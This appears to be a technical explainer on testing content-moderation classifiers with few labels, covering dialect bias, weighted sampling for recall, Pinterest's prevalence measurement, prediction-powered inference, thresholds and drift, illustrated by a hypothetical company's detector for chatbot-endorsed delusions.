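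Sabadin and colleagues propose that classifiers should look for acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret, because these recur across languages even though the vocabulary differs. They do not test this. A definition of endorsed delusions already describes an act, so the company could apply the same policy everywhere. It would still need native speakers to label some real conversations in each major language.

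### Finding and reducing bias

An ordinary gold set is unlikely to reveal a dialect bias. If 20 of its 200 messages are in African American English, a 9-point gap changes about two verdicts and moves overall accuracy by at most one point. Testing on pairs of examples that differ only in dialect or identity is much more sensitive. If nine of 100 pairs changed from harmless to violating and none changed the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance in only about one in 250 tests.

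For delusions, the company could vary the user's dialect, name or religion in one conversation while keeping the claim equally implausible. If a chatbot confirms that a user is the reincarnation of a saint, the classifier should give the same verdict whatever the saint's religion. These variations only cover the groups that somebody thought of, so the company also needs error rates by group on real messages. It should measure both false alarms and misses, because the Hindi result shows that one can hide the other.

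Using several groups of annotators addresses the source of the bias more directly. Sap and colleagues had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rate each post in their larger set. A company could do the same with clinicians and members of different religions. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that tuning a classifier to demographic groups improved accuracy by 22%, while tuning it to individuals improved accuracy by 86%. This suggests that group membership captures only a small part of how people differ. Personal tuning suits a filter that users set for themselves, but a company that applies one policy to everyone still has to choose a single boundary.

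Model personas are a cheap way to find messages on which groups might disagree, but they are poorly suited to settling those disagreements because a persona reflects how the model represents a group.

Written criteria may help annotators label text in an unfamiliar dialect. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), two annotators without criteria rated their confidence at 2 and 3 out of 5, and one had found much of the African American English hard to understand. Two others, who had five hours of training on written criteria, rated theirs at 4.5 and 4. This is weak evidence because there were so few annotators, one of whom had studied the dialect before, and because the ratings measure confidence rather than accuracy.

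Whatever the mix of annotators, the company should keep each person's label, not just the majority verdict. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a classifier that learns to predict both toxicity and annotator disagreement, so that moderators can choose how much predicted disagreement triggers human review. *Venire* (2024) predicts how individual raters would label a comment and is right 82% of the time, but its dataset has more than 500,000 ratings. The company cannot train such a model with a few hundred labels, but it can still read the messages on which annotators split along group lines and decide whether the policy needs a new exemption or the annotators need more context.

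## How can a new classifier be tested with few labels?

The company can train its delusion detector on a few hundred examples, but it may need many more labels to find out how many delusions the detector misses. Suppose a test set has n positives and the detector catches all of them. The true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

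(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The bound is about 3% with 100 positives and about 14% with 20. The table also gives the 95% interval for recall when the detector misses 10% of the positives.

| Positives in the test set | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | Interval for recall after 10% misses | Random labels needed at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 68–99% | 20,000 |
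| 50 | 6% | 78–97% | 50,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 82–95% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 86–93% | 300,000 |

Precision takes much less work to measure than recall, because people only have to read messages the detector has flagged. If half of 200 randomly chosen flags are correct, the estimated precision is 50%, give or take 7 points. Most of the difficulty in testing is therefore in measuring recall.

### Test sets that mislead

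Testing a classifier on positives the company already has can overstate its recall, because the test set leaves out the positives the company failed to find. Suppose a prompted model catches 500 of the 1,000 positives in the traffic, and the company builds its test set from those 500. The prompted model's measured recall is then 100%, but its true recall is 50%. A small model trained on the prompted model's labels might catch 450 of those 500 positives and only 20 of the other 500. Its measured recall would be 90%, and its true recall 47%.

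Testing on examples chosen by active learning is misleading for different reasons. Uncertainty sampling picks messages on which even a good classifier is often wrong, so precision and recall can be much lower than in ordinary use. Positives are also far more common among these messages than in traffic, which raises precision. These effects do not reliably cancel, and they make results like those on Google's curated advertisements hard to interpret.

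Weighting can correct for uneven selection, but only if every message had some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the 100 most uncertain messages gives the others no chance, so labels collected this way are best used for training, not testing.

### Sampling with known probabilities

The company can still concentrate its labels on likely positives if it draws messages at random and records each one's chance of selection, π. A positive with a 1-in-20 chance of selection then stands for 20 positives in the traffic:

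estimated positives = Σ y_i / π_i

Here y_i is 1 if people label message i positive and 0 if they do not. Recall is the estimated number of flagged positives divided by the estimated number of all positives. In this example, the company spends 2,000 labels on a million messages:

| Group | Messages | Labelled | Each positive counts as | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
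| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 45 | 900 |
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 500 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| All other messages | 950,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is 45/500, or 9%, and estimated recall is 900/980, or 92%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 45/46, or 98%. A simple random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about two positives, too few to estimate recall.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling for platforms that must report recall. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people assign every label. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method on finding paragraphs about wages. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range gave a recall estimate with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random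 sampling. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adapts the idea to estimating F1 for rare categories with very few labels.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repeated samples, but a company that draws only one sample can get an estimate that is far off. Suppose the 950,000 low-scoring messages contain 200 positives, so that true recall is 76%. A sample of 1,000 of these messages would contain no positives 81% of the time, and the company would then report 92% recall. If the sample contained one positive, the company would report 47%. Finding none is compatible with as many as 2,800 positives among the low-scoring messages, which would put recall at about 24%.

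Berlin and Swanda's test of long policies has this problem. Each of their 200 flagged conversations represents about 0.04 per 1,000 conversations in real traffic, while each of the 1,000 unflagged ones represents about 1 per 1,000. The disagreement rate behind their 57-fold improvement, 0.4 per 1,000, therefore implies about nine disagreements among the flagged conversations and none among the unflagged ones. They calculated a margin of 0.3 by resampling the data, but resampling a group with no disagreements always gives none. The true rate could be as high as 3.4 per 1,000, which would reduce the improvement to about sevenfold.

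The company needs more labels from the low-scoring group to narrow the range. Ruling out more than 100 missed positives there would take about 28,500 labels, all of them negative. A strong model from another vendor could screen 100,000 of these messages for about $600, at the price worked out earlier, and people could judge the ones it flags. This would find some misses, but only of kinds the second model can detect.

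Labellers also miss more positives when positives are rare, which *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes as the prevalence effect. In the paper's field experiment on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled cases were positive. Labellers missed fewer of them when the cases used to give them feedback were balanced between positives and negatives. The company could mix known positives into the low-scoring messages, which would keep readers alert and let the company measure how many positives they miss.

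### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used unequal sampling every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates what share of all views go to content that violates a policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

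weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers, and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. Of two items with equal views, one with a score of 0.8 is about eight times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.1. A language model then labels the sampled items using the written policy. With C_i for an item's views, Y_i for its label and p_i for its selection probability, the estimate is

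share of views = Σ (C_i Y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i)

In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of positives in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 over sampling by views alone. The number of labels needed probably fell by somewhat smaller factors. In the team's simulation, the share of positives rose 3.8-fold, from 0.5% to 1.9%, and the confidence interval became 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to match that interval.

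Relying more heavily on the score narrows the interval only up to a point. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. When the team made the simulated scores less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

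The system needs fewer human labels because it uses model labels, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy. Dobi and colleagues put the cost per thousand model labels at about 95% below that of human review. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of more than 30-fold, but that is compared with using three human labels per item.

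For a rare harm, the result depends heavily on the model's false-positive rate. If the true rate is θ, the model's recall is r and its false-positive rate is f, the measured rate is

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

With a true rate of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of just 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Pinterest can reverse the formula, which is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

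θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction needs a precise value for f. If people check 3,000 negatives and find three false positives, f could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.29%. At the upper end, the corrected rate would be below zero.

Before launch, Pinterest therefore requires its labelling model to meet a standard on a gold set labelled by policy specialists and to produce measurements close to those from a majority vote of three people. After launch, people label a random part of the daily sample, and the team periodically repeats the gold-set test.

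Similar accuracy and F1 scores in the gold-set test do not show that the model has as low a false-positive rate as human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues describe the model as on par with human review, with accuracy within about 3.2% and F1 within about 0.5%. Those differences match the results for GPT-4.1 in the companion paper by Tian and colleagues, where GPT-4.1's false-positive rate was 20 percentage points above that of a single human reviewer. Its recall was 9 points higher, which kept F1 almost level. GPT-5 with a prompt designed to reduce false positives had a false-positive rate slightly below the reviewer's, but its recall was 10 points lower.

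The gold set is about half positive and includes many difficult cases, so false-positive rates on ordinary content would be much lower. Pinterest also combines models in production. Still, F1 on a balanced gold set is poor evidence of whether a model can measure a rare harm. Human checks of the random part of the daily sample are better evidence, because those items represent what users see.

### Correcting model labels with human ones

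A company with many model labels and a few human ones can combine them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a method that needs no assumptions about the model's accuracy. The model labels a large random sample of N messages. People and the model both label a separate random sample of n messages, and the difference between their labels corrects the model's average error:

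estimate = (mean model label on N) + (mean of human label − model label on n)

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(variance of (human − model) / n + variance of model labels / N)

Suppose the company wants to estimate what share of its detector's flags are correct. A strong model labels 10,000 flagged messages and calls 45% of them positive. People and the model both label another 400. Of these, the model calls 32 positive that people call negative, and 8 negative that people call positive. The correction is (8 − 32)/400, or −6 points, so the estimate is 39%, give or take 3.2 points. If people found 160 positives in the 400, their labels alone would give 40%, give or take 4.8 points. Matching the narrower interval without the model would take about 900 human labels, so using the model reduces the human labels needed by more than half.

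The method can make an estimate less precise when positives are rare. Suppose the company uses it to estimate the base rate in ordinary traffic, with the earlier classifier that has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, 1,000 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Adding the classifier's labels widens the margin to about 0.6 points, because the number of false positives varies more from sample to sample than the small number of actual positives does.

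*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = mean human label on n + λ (mean model label on N − mean model label on n)

A λ of 0 ignores the model, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. The company estimates the best λ from its data. With the best λ, the model's labels multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. In the example with flagged messages, ρ² is about 0.64 and the limit is 2.8. In ordinary traffic, ρ² is only 0.07, so the saving is about 7%.

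In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this limit holds for every unbiased method that uses yes-or-no labels and plain random sampling. They also show that a judge no more accurate than the model it is testing can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and came from using leading models to judge much weaker ones. A company could therefore save more than half its labels by using a far better model to test a small detector, but not when testing its best model.

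High agreement between a model and people does not necessarily reduce the number of human labels a test needs. When a harm is rare, a model that never flags anything agrees with people almost every time but contributes nothing to the estimate.

The adjustable weight also outperforms the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies, using about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 0.27–0.30 wide with the adjustable weight, 0.35–0.44 with the original method and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. But the simplest interval from the human labels alone would be about 0.24–0.26 wide, so there is no sign that the model labels helped. The two LLM judges in that test were often little better than chance.

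Other evidence on model annotators suggests modest savings. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a method that uses the model's confidence to choose which examples people label. It reduced the human labels needed by just over 25% in each of three studies, on politeness, stance and bias. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that when researchers treated model labels as human labels, 30–38% of tests found an effect that did not exist, compared with the intended 5%. Correction largely solved the problem, but when 1,000 human labels were available, using only those labels gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones.

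### A threshold from forty positives

Setting a threshold also uses up labels. In the earlier example, a company with 40 positives and a target recall of 90% set the threshold at the 36th-highest score. Recall on new messages would be below 90% about 63% of the time, because that score depends on which 40 positives the company found.

Setting the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring positive is safer. With n positives, the chance that true recall is below R is then Rⁿ. For 40 positives, the chance of a recall below 90% is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. Even 29 positives would give 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%. However, one odd or mislabelled message can determine the threshold, and the detector may flag far more harmless messages to catch it. Someone should reread the few lowest-scoring positives before the company accepts the threshold.

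The calculation assumes the 40 positives are a random sample of all positives. If the company found them with a prompted model, the recall guarantee covers only delusions that the model can detect. The company might do better to set the threshold by how many flags its reviewers can handle, measure precision on those flags, and report recall as a range.

The company also needs separate positives for the final test. If it tries ten prompts and thresholds on the same 40 positives and keeps the best, part of the best score will be due to luck. With only 50 positives in total, it could set the threshold on 29 and test on the other 21, but even if the classifier caught all 21, its true miss rate could still be 13%.

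### When new data look different

These intervals apply only to messages like those in the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures how much worse classifiers do on other data. The study trained linear probes on four language models to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. It compared ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out.

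Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. The accuracy gap for individual datasets ranged from 1 to 25 points. The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets, and between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

The comparison may overstate the drop for a company that trains on its own traffic, because public datasets differ in format and in what they count as an attack. But the same problem tends to occur on a smaller scale with a new harm. If the company's 50 positives come from eight users, splitting them message by message puts the same user's vocabulary in both the training and test sets, so the company should keep all of a user's messages on one side of the split. It could also leave one kind of delusion out of training at a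 time and test on that kind. If recall on delusions of persecution falls from 90% to 40% when they are left out, the company should expect a similar drop on kinds of delusion it has not yet seen.

### Drift and policy changes

A classifier's accuracy can change after launch because users or the chatbot change, or because someone alters the system. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues separate these causes with two tests. They run the labelling model on the newest gold-set items to check whether it handles new content, and they rerun the same model and prompt on a fixed version of the gold set. If the score on the fixed set changes, the cause must be technical, such as a software bug or an unannounced change in a dependency.

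Specialists label new gold-set items chosen by a method much like discriminative active learning, which mostly picks items unlike those already in the set. Because the new items are deliberately unusual, accuracy on them should not be treated as accuracy on ordinary traffic.

Small weekly checks detect only large changes. If precision is around 50% and people label 100 random flags a week, the company can reliably detect a change of about 20 points from one week to the next. Detecting a 10-point change takes 400 labels a week. A drop in recall is harder to detect because it may appear only as fewer flags, which could also happen if the chatbot has improved. The company can pool its random samples of unflagged messages over several months, but it would then detect the drop months late.

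When a harm is rare, labelling errors mostly raise its measured rate, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect. Before accepting that the rise is real, they relabel the same items and send the positives that most affect the estimate to specialists.

Revising the policy changes what the company is measuring, so recall before the revision can't be compared with recall after it. Suppose the detector catches 54 of 60 positives, a recall of 90%. The company then rules that the exemption for fiction ends when the user asks whether the story is true. Three of the 54 become negatives, and 18 former negatives become positives, of which the detector catches 6. The same detector now catches 57 of 75 positives, a recall of 76%.

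When a policy changes, Pinterest has specialists relabel the gold set under the new policy, then compares the two sets of labels to see which ones changed. It evaluates every labeller, human or model, against the new labels only. The company could do the same with its weighted sample, which remains valid after relabelling because the selection probabilities do not depend on the labels. However, the sample may contain few of the newly prohibited messages, especially if the old detector gave them low scores. To measure recall on those messages with any precision, the company would need to score its traffic with the revised policy and draw a new sample.
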